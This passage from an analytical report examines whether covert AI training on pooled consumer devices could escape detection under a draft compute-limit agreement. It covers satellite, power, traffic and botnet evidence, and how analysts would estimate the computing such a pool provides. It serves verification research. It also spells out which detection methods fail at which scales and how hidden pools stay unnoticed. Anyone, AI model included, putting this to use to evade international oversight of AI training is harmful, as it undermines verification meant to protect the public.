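The Malaysian search also depended on a power company that worked with the police. A foreign government would have to obtain meter readings through espionage or persuade the country to share them. Without the readings, it could look for new substations and power lines in satellite images, but a 12.5 MW collection might fit into an old factory that already has a large enough power connection.

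The best-documented discovery of consumer devices gathered in one place shows that electricity can be a misleading sign. In July 2021 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, said it had found the country's largest underground cryptocurrency farm in a former warehouse in Vinnytsia. It seized 3,800 game consoles, more than 500 graphics cards and 50 processors. The operators had supposedly stolen electricity worth $186,200 to $259,300 a month.

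The account changed within a week. ForkLog's *SBU-discovered data centre in Vinnytsia ran bot-boosting, not mining* (2021) reports that, according to an SBU source, the consoles were PlayStation 4 Slims that automatically played a football video game so that the operators could sell the accounts. The local power company said it had detected no theft. The loss estimate was also doubtful, because at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour it implies a load of 2.5 to 3.5 MW, and the seized equipment could hardly have drawn 1 MW.

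The 3,800 consoles were also much less powerful than they looked. At 1.84 trillion FLOP/s each, they amounted to about 7 H100-equivalents, less than half the draft agreement's limit of 16. If the graphics cards were comparable to Nvidia's RTX 3090, at about 71 trillion FLOP/s each, 500 of them came to 36 H100-equivalents. An inspector who judged the site by the number of devices would have concentrated on the consoles rather than the more powerful graphics cards.

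### Heat and satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a computing site uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often visible from above. When Epoch AI searches satellite images for AI data centres, it looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and it uses building permits to find the right address.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why cooling towers can help reveal large sites. The towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and they usually serve very large buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 m², so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual.

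A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling equipment resembles the air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

The evidence for a limit of about 10 MW comes from a single image classifier, a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies satellite images of data centres. In its test, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses show that small sites are difficult to recognise, but are too few to locate the limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

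Knowing where to look is also harder than recognising a data centre in an image. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites are too obscure for its methods and that the catalogue is missing many sites below 100 MW. A 12.5 MW site is well below that size.

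At 500 per square metre, phones would give off about half as much heat per square metre as a building full of H100s, so large fans might be enough to cool them in a cool climate. Phones contain batteries, so a site full of them might have no backup generators. A program trained to recognise data centres by their cooling towers and generators could therefore miss such a site even above 10 MW.

The phones would still release about 12.5 MW of heat, day and night, which is 2.5 times what full sunlight delivers to a 5,000 m² roof. Thermal satellites can already detect activity at much larger sites. In December 2025, the satellite company SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations. SatVu chose one of the largest mines in the country and knew where it was, so the image is little evidence of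 how easily the company could find a 12.5 MW site. It would also be impossible to tell from heat alone whether the machines were phones training a model or bitcoin miners.

### Network links and waste

Phones in a pool exchange a lot of data, but nearly all of it would stay inside the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the traffic that leaves a training site is modest and intermittent, so a foreign service that intercepts internet traffic may learn little. Sensors near the building could pick up noise, vibration or radio signals, which helps to confirm a suspected site but not to find an unknown one. Sellers of network equipment might know more, because the operator would need about 52,000 switches at 48 phones per switch.

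SIM servers, another kind of massed equipment, differ in this important respect. They connect many SIM cards to the mobile network at once, and whoever controls them can send calls and messages from thousands of numbers. In September 2025 the U.S. Secret Service (2025) announced that it had dismantled a network of more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards around New York. A week later, Katersky, Margolin and Simpson (2025), in *Thwarted plot to cripple cell service in New York*, reported that agents had found another 200,000 cards in New Jersey.

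Investigators found these sites because the equipment's use affected people outside them, not because of its power use or heat. Miller and Tebor (2025), in *The Secret Service traced swatting threats against officials*, report that someone had used the network for hoax emergency calls about American officials. Investigators traced the calls to an apartment outside New York City and then found other rented rooms, all of them unattended. A training project would leave no such calls to trace, because it produces only a file of numbers and its phones don't need SIM cards.

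A case in Latvia fits the same pattern. The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025) reports that police seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active SIM cards in October 2025. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) links the network to more than 3,000 fraud victims, each of whom could have complained to the police.

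The purpose of the New York equipment also remained open to dispute after the seizure. The Secret Service stressed that the equipment could disable mobile phone towers, while 404 Media's *The SIM Farm Hardware Seized by the Secret Service* found that ticket scalpers commonly use the same hardware to get around Ticketmaster's limits.

Waste is a weaker sign, but it would continue for as long as the project did. If 1 per cent of the phones failed each month, the operator would have to dispose of about five tonnes of them, and a recycler might notice a steady supply of identical models. However, refurbishers discard similar material.

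### How detection depends on size

The draft agreement includes two tables that rate methods for finding AI chips, one for a country searching its own territory and one for foreign governments checking the result. The ratings are the drafters' judgements, not test results. The table below gives the sizes, in H100-equivalents, at which the drafters consider each method useful. Its last column adds how each method would probably change if the site contained consumer devices.

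| Method | Domestic search | International checks | With consumer devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful from 16 up | Very useful from 16 up | Worse: shops and warehouses would also have to report |
| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful from 1,000 up, some use at 16 and 100 | Very useful from 16 up | Much worse |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful from 10,000 up, some use at 1,000 | Same | Better for inefficient phone pools, little change for gaming cards |
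| Power monitoring | Some use from 10,000 up | Very useful from 10,000 up | Better for inefficient phone pools, little change for gaming cards |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Very useful from 100 up, some use at 16 | Some use from 16 up | Better for phones: more workers |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful at 16 and 100, some use at 1,000 | Very useful from 16 to 10,000 | Much worse: the trade is legal |
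| Whistleblowers | Some use from 16 up | Very useful from 16 up | Mixed: more witnesses, less obvious purpose |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100 up, some use at 16 | Same | Better for phones: harder to move |

No method has a rating at one H100-equivalent, which is about 250 of the phones in the example. The drafters expect to register sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement, sites above 1,000 by the tenth day and sites above 100 by the hundredth. Registering the rest, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take two years. For the smaller sites, the schedule relies heavily on sales records, and consumer devices are hardest to trace at those sizes.

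Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They consider a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, but think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice if somebody does. Their upper bound comes from sales records, which leave around a million AI chips unaccounted for. Consumer devices have no comparable bound, because most of the world's phones would be unaccounted for in the same sense.

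Phones' bulk helps detection most during inspections. The draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and let them watch the site and search vehicles in the meantime. Nobody could remove 500 tonnes of phones in that time without being seen, but 600 gaming cards weigh only about a tonne. The draft permits at most 20 such inspections per country each year, though, which is far fewer than the number of buildings with suspicious electricity bills.

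Inefficiency would also raise a phone project's power use. About 63 working H100s could complete the forbidden run in a year, drawing roughly 80 kW, while phones would need between 160 kW and 16 MW. Satellite detection becomes reliable at 10 MW, the power used by 2 million phones, so satellites would reliably reveal a year-long run only if phones pooled nearly as badly as the most pessimistic estimate assumes. If phones pooled well, the run would take 32,000 of them, which would use about as much power as two average mining sites in Malaysia.

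Gaming cards are harder to detect by their power use, because the 200 to 600 cards needed for the same run would draw about as much power as a large supermarket. The cards would draw between 115 and 345 kW, and the computers that hold them would add to that.

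## Signs left by devices that stay with their owners

An operator who leaves devices with their owners needs no warehouse, bulk orders or large power connection, so satellite images and customs records are of little use in finding the pool of devices. But the operator must put software on every device, run servers that coordinate the work, and move data over networks that other companies own. Many outsiders, including the device owners, therefore have a chance to notice signs of this activity.

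How much each of them can see depends on why the owners take part. Owners may volunteer or accept payment, they may have installed an app or update without knowing what it does, or their government may have ordered them to take part.

| Who might notice | Volunteers and paid participants | Owners who do not know | Participation ordered by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Know they take part, but perhaps not what they are computing | Heat, battery wear, data use | Know about the app, but may be unable to refuse it |
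| Phone makers | Heavy processor and battery use in diagnostic reports | The same, with a reason to act | The same, but may be under orders |
| App stores | A public listing | Suspicious code, complaints | Little, if the state controls the store |
| Network operators | Large uploads every night | The same | The same, but answer to the state |
| Security researchers | Can join and study the software | Can buy devices and take them apart | May be at risk at home, need a copy abroad |
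| Foreign services | Public recruitment | Published research, their own collection | A copy of the software, informants, some intercepted traffic |

### What each device would upload

How much a device uploads depends heavily on the training method. In the pipeline described earlier, a phone running at 1 trillion FLOP/s takes about 7.6 seconds per text, or about 3,800 texts in an eight-hour night. With 100-fold compression, it uploads 1.7 MB per text, or about 6 GB a night, and downloads about as much.

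The table compares this with other methods and with ordinary use. The 21-minute interval roughly matches the one in the Covenant-72B run. The figure for a phone's ordinary use is a rough guess.

| Activity | Upload |
|---|---|
| Phone in a pipeline for eight hours, no compression | about 640 GB (a 20 Mbit/s connection could carry only about 70 GB) |
| Phone in a pipeline for eight hours, 100-fold compression | about 6 GB |
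| Home computer training a 7-billion-parameter model for eight hours, compressed update every 21 minutes | about 4 GB |
| Phone training an adapter for eight hours, hourly update | under 0.5 GB |
| Phone writing trial answers for eight hours | about 3 MB |
| One-hour video call | about 0.7 GB |
| Ordinary phone use, whole day | about 0.3 GB |

A phone in the compressed pipeline would therefore upload about 20 times as much as usual. An internet provider sees only the household's total, which might normally be 2 GB a day, so the increase would be proportionally smaller but still obvious to anyone who checked. Backing up a long video can also take several gigabytes, but a backup mostly sends data one way, to a well-known company, and then stops, while a pipeline would send and receive data all night, every night.

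A phone generating trial answers for reinforcement learning would be almost impossible to detect from its uploads. It would have to download gigabytes to keep its copy of the model up to date, but streaming films also takes gigabytes of downloads.

Inefficiency also makes each device harder to notice. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 95,000 of these phones a year if they never waited for one another, and together they would upload 570,000 GB a night, or 6 GB each. If they waited 80 per cent of the time, the run would need 475,000 phones, but each would upload only 1.2 GB. At the lowest pooling efficiency estimated earlier, 0.5 per cent, it would need 19 million phones uploading 30 MB each, far less than their ordinary data use. This assumes that the phones lose the time by waiting, since repeating lost work would add traffic. Such an inefficient pool is easier to find through its software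 than through its traffic, because the software has to be on many more phones.

### Heat, batteries and electricity bills

A phone that draws 4 watts for eight hours a night uses about 12 kWh a year, which costs less than $2 at 15 cents per kWh, too little for any owner to notice. An RTX 5090 running for the same hours would add about $20 a month to the bill, and its fans would be audible.

Heat is a better sign on phones. The Register's *Android trojan has miner so aggressive it can bork your battery* (2017) describes Loapi, a malicious app that mined cryptocurrency. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky left it running on a test phone, and within a few days the battery had swollen and bent the cover. Loapi was also easy to notice because it repeatedly prompted the user for administrator rights until they agreed, according to Kaspersky's research site, Securelist.

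A training app that ran at lower intensity, while the phone was charging, would be much harder to notice. The News' *Your phone may have malware* advises owners to look for fast battery drain, unexplained heat and high data use, but notes that wear causes similar symptoms in older phones and that people with unlimited data rarely check how much they use. An iPhone owner would have a clearer sign under the current rules, because the screen would have to stay on while the app ran.

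### Volunteers and paid participants

Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, is the best evidence of how much computing volunteers can provide. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months of 2020, as people looked for ways to help fight COVID-19. By the paper's conservative estimate, the project peaked at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, from about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million processor cores. That was five times the peak speed of the fastest traditional supercomputer of the time.

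Dividing that speed by the H100's gives about 1,000 H100-equivalents, although the comparison is loose because protein simulations generally use more precise arithmetic. Graphics cards have improved much since then. 280,000 new cards would have a combined peak speed of about 14,000 H100-equivalents, using the average of 50 trillion FLOP/s per card assumed earlier.

Folding@home could use so many home computers because its tasks are independent. The server sends each computer a small simulation, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days, and the computer contacts the server again only when it has finished. A slow computer does not delay the others, and if an owner switches one off, the project loses at most one task. Devices that train a single model together have to exchange data far more often, so the project's size is weak evidence of how well a pool of the same size could train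 a model.

The simulations by Zimmerman and colleagues are better evidence that consumer devices could generate the trial answers used in reinforcement learning. For some of them, the team ran a batch, ranked the results and started the next batch from the most promising ones. A trainer who collects and scores answers from thousands of devices would work in much the same way.

Anyone who recruits a million volunteers has to do it in public, so a foreign intelligence service could join the project and study its software. It might still have trouble estimating the project's size, since even Folding@home's organisers had to count the processors that took part over three days and assume a speed for each. If a project's organisers described a training run as medical research, most volunteers would have no easy way to check.

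Payment might attract people who have no interest in the cause. Some residential proxy services pay owners to share their internet connections, then rent those connections to customers who want their traffic to appear to come from a home. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts IPIDEA* (2026) describes one such network, which offered some users "easy cash" for unused bandwidth and added others without their knowledge through ordinary-looking apps that contained its software. An investigator who found the software on a phone would therefore not know whether the owner had agreed.

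People may be less willing to share their processors. When the Apple news site 9to5Mac asked readers whether they would let an app mine cryptocurrency in exchange for premium features, more than three-quarters said no. The poll doesn't represent phone owners in general, and the proposed exchange didn't include cash.

### Covert mining

Like covert training, covert cryptocurrency mining runs long calculations on other people's processors. In the most relevant case, the New Jersey Attorney General alleged that E-Sports Entertainment, a company whose software stops players from cheating, used its customers' gaming cards to mine bitcoin from 12 to 30 April 2013. The code ran only while customers were away from their computers. According to PCGamesN, the state said the mining involved 14,000 machines and brought in $3,500. PCGamesN also reported that users discovered the code themselves. The company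 settled the case but denied the allegations.

If the customers had all owned RTX 5090s and never used them themselves, the pool might just have completed a forbidden run in the 18 days before anyone found it. In that time, 14,000 cards do as much work as 690 cards running for a year, and the earlier estimate for a forbidden run on dispersed top gaming cards was 500 to 6,000 cards for a year. Real customers would have had slower cards and used them every day, so the run would almost certainly have been unfinished.

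Platform companies responded to cryptocurrency mining with general rules. Fortune's *Apple Bans Cryptocurrency Mining From Its iOS and Mac App Stores* (2018) reports that Apple forbade apps to run unrelated background processes, such as mining. Under the same guideline, apps must not drain the battery quickly or generate excessive heat. Apple could apply this guideline to hidden training without rewording it. Google bars apps in its Play store from mining on the device but allows them to manage mining elsewhere. Neither company's rule clearly covers an app that openly trains a model with the owner's consent, although Apple could object to the heat.

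Hidden training might also be hard to tell from legitimate training, because millions of phones already train Google's keyboard models. The updates from keyboard training are only about 11 MB, though, so a reviewer who saw gigabytes leaving a phone would have good reason to look closer.

### Networks of hijacked devices

Criminals have put hidden software on far more devices than any volunteer project has attracted. A network of devices controlled this way is called a botnet. The table lists the largest recent botnets of consumer devices and one older botnet that lasted unusually long.

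| Network | Devices | How it came to light | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigpanzi | 170,000 active daily | Researchers registered two expired control addresses | About eight years |
| BADBOX | 74,000 at first count | A buyer noticed odd traffic from a TV box | Unknown |
| BADBOX 2.0 | 1 million to over 10 million | Researchers kept watching BADBOX's servers | Perhaps more than three years |
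| IPIDEA | Over 9 million phones | Heavy traffic from home addresses | Years |
| Kimwolf | About 2 million | A sample of its software, a very busy control address | About two months |
| XCPE | 1.3 million, with links to 10 million more | Google and its partners investigated, partly by dismantling devices | Not published |

Bitsight's *BADBOX Botnet Is Back* traces the BADBOX investigation to April 2023, when Daniel Milisic, a security researcher, became suspicious of the way an Android TV box he had bought communicated. Investigators then counted about 74,000 devices and thought they had shut the network down. Bitsight later found more than 192,000, of which 160,000 belonged to models that nobody had linked to BADBOX before, including a smartphone.

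HUMAN Security, a company that investigates advertising fraud, kept watching the remains of the network for more than a year. In the spring of 2024 it found new control servers with test versions of the hidden software. The company's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2025) explains that one server contained a list of software versions for particular device models, so the researchers bought those models and studied them in a lab. The owners had little reason to be suspicious, because the infected apps worked normally.

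Nobody knows exactly how long this had been going on before the new servers were found. Krebs on Security (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's website, published a screenshot of BADBOX 2.0's control panel in which the oldest account dated from November 2020. That gives an upper estimate of three and a half years, because an account may be older than the network it controls.

The number of devices is also uncertain. HUMAN Security estimated more than a million in January 2025, while Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) gave more than 10 million six months later. Growth probably explains only part of the difference, because counting methods vary. One method is to take over domains that infected devices contact and count the connections. HUMAN Security reported that about 3.5 million different IP addresses had contacted domains linked to BADBOX 2.0 and two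 related programs. But several devices can share an IP address, and one device can have several over time.

The servers that coordinate a network of devices can be very conspicuous. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that a domain controlling the Kimwolf botnet briefly overtook Google at the top of Cloudflare's ranking of the world's most popular domains. According to CyberScoop, Kimwolf began in August 2025 and topped the ranking in late October. By then XLab had a sample of the software, and the network grew to more than 2 million TV devices. Training software that contacted its servers once an hour would probably attract less attention, though a pipeline also needs constant traffic between devices.

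IPIDEA is the closest match to a training pool because it consisted largely of phones and moved a lot of data. Jacobs reports in *Google dismantles massive proxy network* that more than 600 apps contained its software and that Google noticed the volume of traffic leaving ordinary homes. The software used permissions that Android already allowed, which made it harder to recognise as malicious.

### What botnets say about detecting a training pool

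Researchers and platform companies usually discovered these networks, rather than the owners of the devices, and they had strong reasons to look. BADBOX 2.0 defrauded advertisers who pay Google, and Google's advertising team identified the threat on Google's side. Kimwolf attacked other computers, and criminals and spies used IPIDEA to hide where their traffic came from. A training pool would not defraud advertisers or attack anyone, so fewer people would look for it.

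Most of the infected devices would also have been poor at training. A cheap TV box might reach 0.05 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic (a rough guess) and often has only 1 to 4 GB of memory. Ten million of them would amount to about 500 H100-equivalents at peak speed, and most could not hold the 5 GB that one block of the example model needs. IPIDEA's 9 million phones are more worrying. At 1.5 trillion FLOP/s each, they would amount to nearly 14,000 H100-equivalents. A year-long forbidden run would need between 475,000 and 19 million phones, each sustaining 1 trillion FLOP/s for eight hours a night, depending on how well their computing power can be pooled. A network of IPIDEA's size may or may not have been large enough.

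Botnet operators have kept hidden software on millions of devices for years, but carrying proxy traffic hardly burdens a phone. Training would use most of a phone's processor and memory for hours, so the botnets' survival does not show that owners would fail to notice a program that made their phones hot every night.

The known cases also exclude networks that nobody has found, so they cannot show what share of networks investigators detect. Investigators have often found the largest ones, but Bigpanzi lasted about eight years, and BADBOX turned out to be much larger after investigators thought they had shut it down. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxy networks, called even the count for XCPE "highly conservative", according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

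Smaller networks may last longer because they attract less attention. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes preinstalled software that the security company Bitdefender observed on phones in more than 150 countries over about two years. The phones' owners could not remove it.

The time before discovery matters more for training than for fraud. Shutting down a fraud network after three years still stops further losses, but a training run might take a year, and its operator would keep the finished model if investigators found the pool afterwards.

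### When a state gives the order

Google stopped IPIDEA by getting a court order against the domains that controlled the network, and it changed Android's built-in protection to block the software. These measures would hardly work against a government that controls its country's networks and app stores. Foreign courts would have no power over control servers inside the country. Most Android phones in China already come without Google's services, so Google learns little from them. Internet providers would see the uploads, but they would report them to the government that had ordered the training.

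The XCPE botnet shows how much a manufacturer can do without a state's help. Google concluded in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, had itself built the hidden software into its products to make money. Google requires manufacturers to pass security tests, but Videostrong's boxes loaded the software when their owners first switched them on, as Krebs on Security explains. Google reported no sign of a government order. A government that gave such an order could choose a much larger manufacturer and punish employees who talked.

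Investigators outside China could study XCPE because its boxes were sold around the world. A state that limited its software to phones at home would give foreigners fewer copies to study, but it could hardly keep all of the millions of copies from them. People travel, emigrate and sell used phones abroad, and an intelligence service needs only one phone to start analyzing the software. Finding nothing suspicious on a phone would prove less than finding the software, because operators can send different software to different devices. BADBOX 2.0's operators divided their devices into groups and decided what each group would run.

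Foreign interception would also be less useful than against an international botnet. Data that passes between homes in one country may never cross a border, and encryption would hide its contents. An intelligence service inside the network could still observe which devices exchanged data and how much. Baker and colleagues think a state may be able to gather intelligence without the other side's cooperation, but they warn that third parties have difficulty verifying the results. Scher and Thiergart expect well-resourced states to be the main threat to an agreement, so other countries would most need to detect a state's domestic network, which is also the hardest kind for them to observe.

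The state's greatest weakness may be the number of people involved. Orders to install software on every phone have become public before. Russia has openly required sellers to preinstall a state-backed messenger called Max since September 2025. India privately told phone makers in November 2025 to install a government security app, but the order leaked within days and the government withdrew it after protests. Several of those phone makers were foreign companies with a reputation to protect. Fewer people would be willing to reveal an order that went only to domestic firms in a country without a free press.

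## How analysts would judge what they found

An intelligence service that finds a large collection of consumer devices still has to work out what they are for and how much AI training they could do. Governments have made similar judgements about other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Analysts can learn from their mixed record with game consoles and a shipment of aluminium tubes.

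### Export controls on the PlayStation 2

In March 2000 Japan's Trade Ministry placed export controls on Sony's new PlayStation 2. A Japanese newspaper, cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, explained that parts of the console could process detailed images quickly, as missile guidance systems do. According to Widescreen Review, the console fell into the legal category of "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons" and was the first console to come under Japan's foreign trade law.

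The ministry's reasons changed. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reports that the ministry first objected to the console's encryption technology and only in April added that the components might be usable in weapons. By 18 April it was simplifying the procedure. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explaining that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product". Sony had described the controls as little more than extra paperwork, as Widescreen Review also reports.

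The ministry knew something about the components and inferred what a weapons maker might do with them, but it offered no public evidence that anyone had tried. Such an inference may be enough to justify requiring a licence, though it provides very little evidence of what a particular buyer intends. The distinction was soon lost, and by the end of the year the legal news service Out-Law was writing that Japan had classified the PlayStation 2 as a military weapon.

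### The consoles supposedly bound for Iraq

On 19 December 2000, the news site WorldNetDaily reported that buyers had shipped as many as 4,000 PlayStation 2s from the United States to Iraq, citing a secret report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service (Farah 2000). According to Out-Law, the DIA thought the consoles might control missiles or unmanned aircraft. Iraq had a plausible motive to buy consoles, because United Nations sanctions banned sales of computer hardware to the country but did not cover consoles.

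Investigators confirmed much less. *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations* (Dunne, 2000) summarises what government sources told NBC News. An informant had warned US Customs that a group with ties to Iraq was buying thousands of PlayStations from toy shops in Detroit. Investigators found that the group had failed to get any PlayStation 2s and had bought 1,400 original PlayStations instead. They could not confirm that these had gone to Iraq. Sony called the reports groundless, according to *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried* (Krebs, 2000). No government seems to have published the DIA report.

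The consoles' combined computing power depended heavily on the model. The original PlayStation's processor had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, so 1,400 of them would provide almost no FLOP/s. Sony rated the PlayStation 2 at 6.2 billion FLOP/s, which gives about 25 trillion for 4,000 consoles. That was twice the peak speed of ASCI White, then the world's fastest supercomputer, although ASCI White did more precise arithmetic.

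Few specialists believed Iraq could have used this speed. Huffman (2000) reported that defence and video game experts doubted the consoles' military value, and *The dangers that lie ahead* (The Japan Times, 2001) cited experts who said PlayStations could not work in parallel at all. Each console had only 32 MB of memory, and Sony did not yet sell a network adapter or software for general computing.

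Sony later sold both, and in 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois linked about 70 PlayStation 2s into a working cluster. So the experts were probably right about what Iraq could have done in 2000, but wrong to treat the obstacle as permanent.

### The Air Force's PlayStation 3s

Consoles eventually proved useful for military computing. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory completed the Condor Cluster in Rome, New York, using 1,760 PlayStation 3s, 168 graphics processors and 84 servers. The laboratory rated it at about 500 trillion FLOP/s and put the cost at about $2 million, a tenth or less of what it expected to pay for a comparable machine. Its planned uses included processing radar images and recognising patterns in them.

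These jobs suited the hardware because they split easily into separate pieces. A PlayStation 3 had 256 MB of main memory and a 1 Gbit/s network port, so the cluster would have done badly at work that required consoles to exchange data constantly. The consoles, at roughly 150 billion FLOP/s each, supplied only about half of the cluster's rated speed. Much of the rest came from the graphics processors, though there were only a tenth as many of them.

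The project also depended on Sony. Early PlayStation 3s let owners install Linux, but Sony left the option out of newer models and removed it from existing consoles in an April 2010 update. Someone who bought 1,760 new consoles a year later would have had the same processors but no permitted way to build the same computer, and an analyst could not have told the two purchases apart by counting consoles.

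### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy up to 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. Jordanian authorities seized a shipment, so American analysts could examine real tubes. The analysts knew each tube was 81 mm wide and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick, but they disagreed about what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

CIA analysts thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. They pointed to the strong alloy, the precision Iraq demanded, the high price and Iraq's attempts to hide the purchase. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuges. They noted that Iraq had used tubes of the same size in artillery rockets since the 1980s.

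The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, sided with the CIA. It reported that most agencies saw Iraq's pursuit of the tubes as part of the "compelling evidence" that Iraq was reviving uranium enrichment. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. The Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who could have corrected the mistake, advised that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets.

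After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons programmes and found no revived centrifuge programme. It concluded in 2004 that rocket production best explained the tubes. A presidential commission agreed in 2005 and criticised the Army's specialists in particular. The Department of Energy had been right about the tubes but still accepted, for other reasons, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau had doubted both claims.

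Iraq could perhaps have turned the tubes into poor centrifuges with enough work, so showing that this was physically possible couldn't settle the argument. It was more useful to ask whether rockets or centrifuges better explained the details. The tubes' dimensions matched an existing rocket and would have been an odd choice for a centrifuge. Secrecy didn't help distinguish the two explanations, because sanctions gave Iraq a reason to hide either purchase.

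The same reasoning applies to a building full of phones. Heavy electricity use, racks and a secretive tenant fit a phone farm about as well as they fit a training project. Fast cables between the phones would fit training much better, while thousands of SIM cards would point towards a phone farm.

### Estimating effective computing

The purpose of a collection is only half of the judgement. Analysts also need to estimate how much training it could do, and they can do this by multiplying five quantities:

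Effective computing = devices × peak speed × usable share × availability × pooling efficiency

Availability is the share of time a device spends working. The usable share and pooling efficiency are the same quantities as in the earlier estimates for single devices and for pools.

Suppose analysts know of a million phones, each with a peak speed of 4 trillion FLOP/s. Their combined peak is 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents. That is 250 times the hardware limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. At that speed, the phones would complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days.

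The other three factors reduce the speed considerably. The ranges below are illustrative, but they roughly follow the measurements and simulations described earlier.

| Factor | Low | High | Spread | Spread in the result if this factor were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable share | 5% | 40% | 8-fold | 150-fold |
| Availability | 30% | 90% | 3-fold | 400-fold |
| Pooling efficiency | 1% | 50% | 50-fold | 24-fold |

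With all three factors at their highest, the phones run at 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 18 per cent of their peak speed, or 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the run takes about 16 days. With all three at their lowest, they run at 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.015 per cent, or 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the run takes about 53 years. The million phones could therefore be as fast as 1,440 working H100s or about as fast as one.

The longest possible run is 1,200 times as long as the shortest, and pooling efficiency accounts for more of this gap than the other two factors combined. Knowing exactly how many hours each phone worked would hardly help, because the longest possible run would still be 400 times as long as the shortest.

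The three factors are unlikely to all be at their best, or all at their worst, at the same time. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that they vary independently and that equal ratios are equally likely, so that a pooling efficiency between 1 and 2 per cent is as likely as one between 10 and 20. The run then has an 80 per cent chance of taking between about three months and nine years, with a median of 18 months, and about a 40 per cent chance of finishing within a year. These assumptions were chosen for convenience and are not well supported, and different ones could easily move the 40 per cent to 20 or 60.

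Estimates for AI data centres are far more precise. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that Epoch AI is 80 per cent confident that a site's true capacity is between 66 and 150 per cent of its estimate, a 2.3-fold range. The equivalent range for the phones is 34-fold. Epoch AI's main difficulty is inferring power use from cooling equipment, and Jacobs notes in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* that fan speed alone can change the answer by a factor of two. Epoch AI can make more precise estimates because it already knows roughly how efficiently AI chips work together, which nobody knows about phones.

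The factors also depend on one another, since gathered phones have higher availability and better links than dispersed ones. If the phones are gathered, with 90 per cent availability and a pooling efficiency of 5 to 50 per cent, the run takes between 16 days and three and a half years. If they are dispersed, with 30 per cent availability and a pooling efficiency of 1 to 20 per cent, it takes between four months and 53 years. Finding out where the phones are would therefore remove much of the uncertainty.

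The example treats the number of phones and their peak speed as known, but both would be uncertain in practice. Published counts of devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet differed by a factor of ten, and an average phone might have a peak speed of 1.5 trillion FLOP/s instead of 4 trillion.

### Tests that would narrow the range

Analysts can buy the same phones, and a few dozen would be enough to measure the peak speed and how quickly the phones slow down as they heat up. However, the usable share of that peak speed also depends on software, so the test would show what the analysts' own engineers can achieve, and the operator's engineers may be better or worse.

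Pooling efficiency is harder to test. A trial cluster of 1,000 phones would cost about half a million dollars at $500 each, plus staff salaries. Analysts would learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If 1,000 phones kept only 2 per cent of their usable speed, a million phones using the same method would hardly do better, because losses generally grow with the number of devices. After a good result, analysts would still have to extrapolate a thousandfold to estimate those losses.

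A copy of the operator's software would probably be more useful than either test. It would show whether the phones calculate gradients or only run a finished model, which would help analysts assess both the purpose of the collection and its power. It would also show how the operator divides the model, how often the phones exchange data and how much they compress it. Analysts could use these details to calculate how long the phones spend waiting.

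A project's staff are a useful sign for similar reasons. Few people have made training work over slow connections, so analysts would raise their estimate for a project that employed several of them. If nobody on the project had written special software, the phones would either train models very badly or be doing something else.

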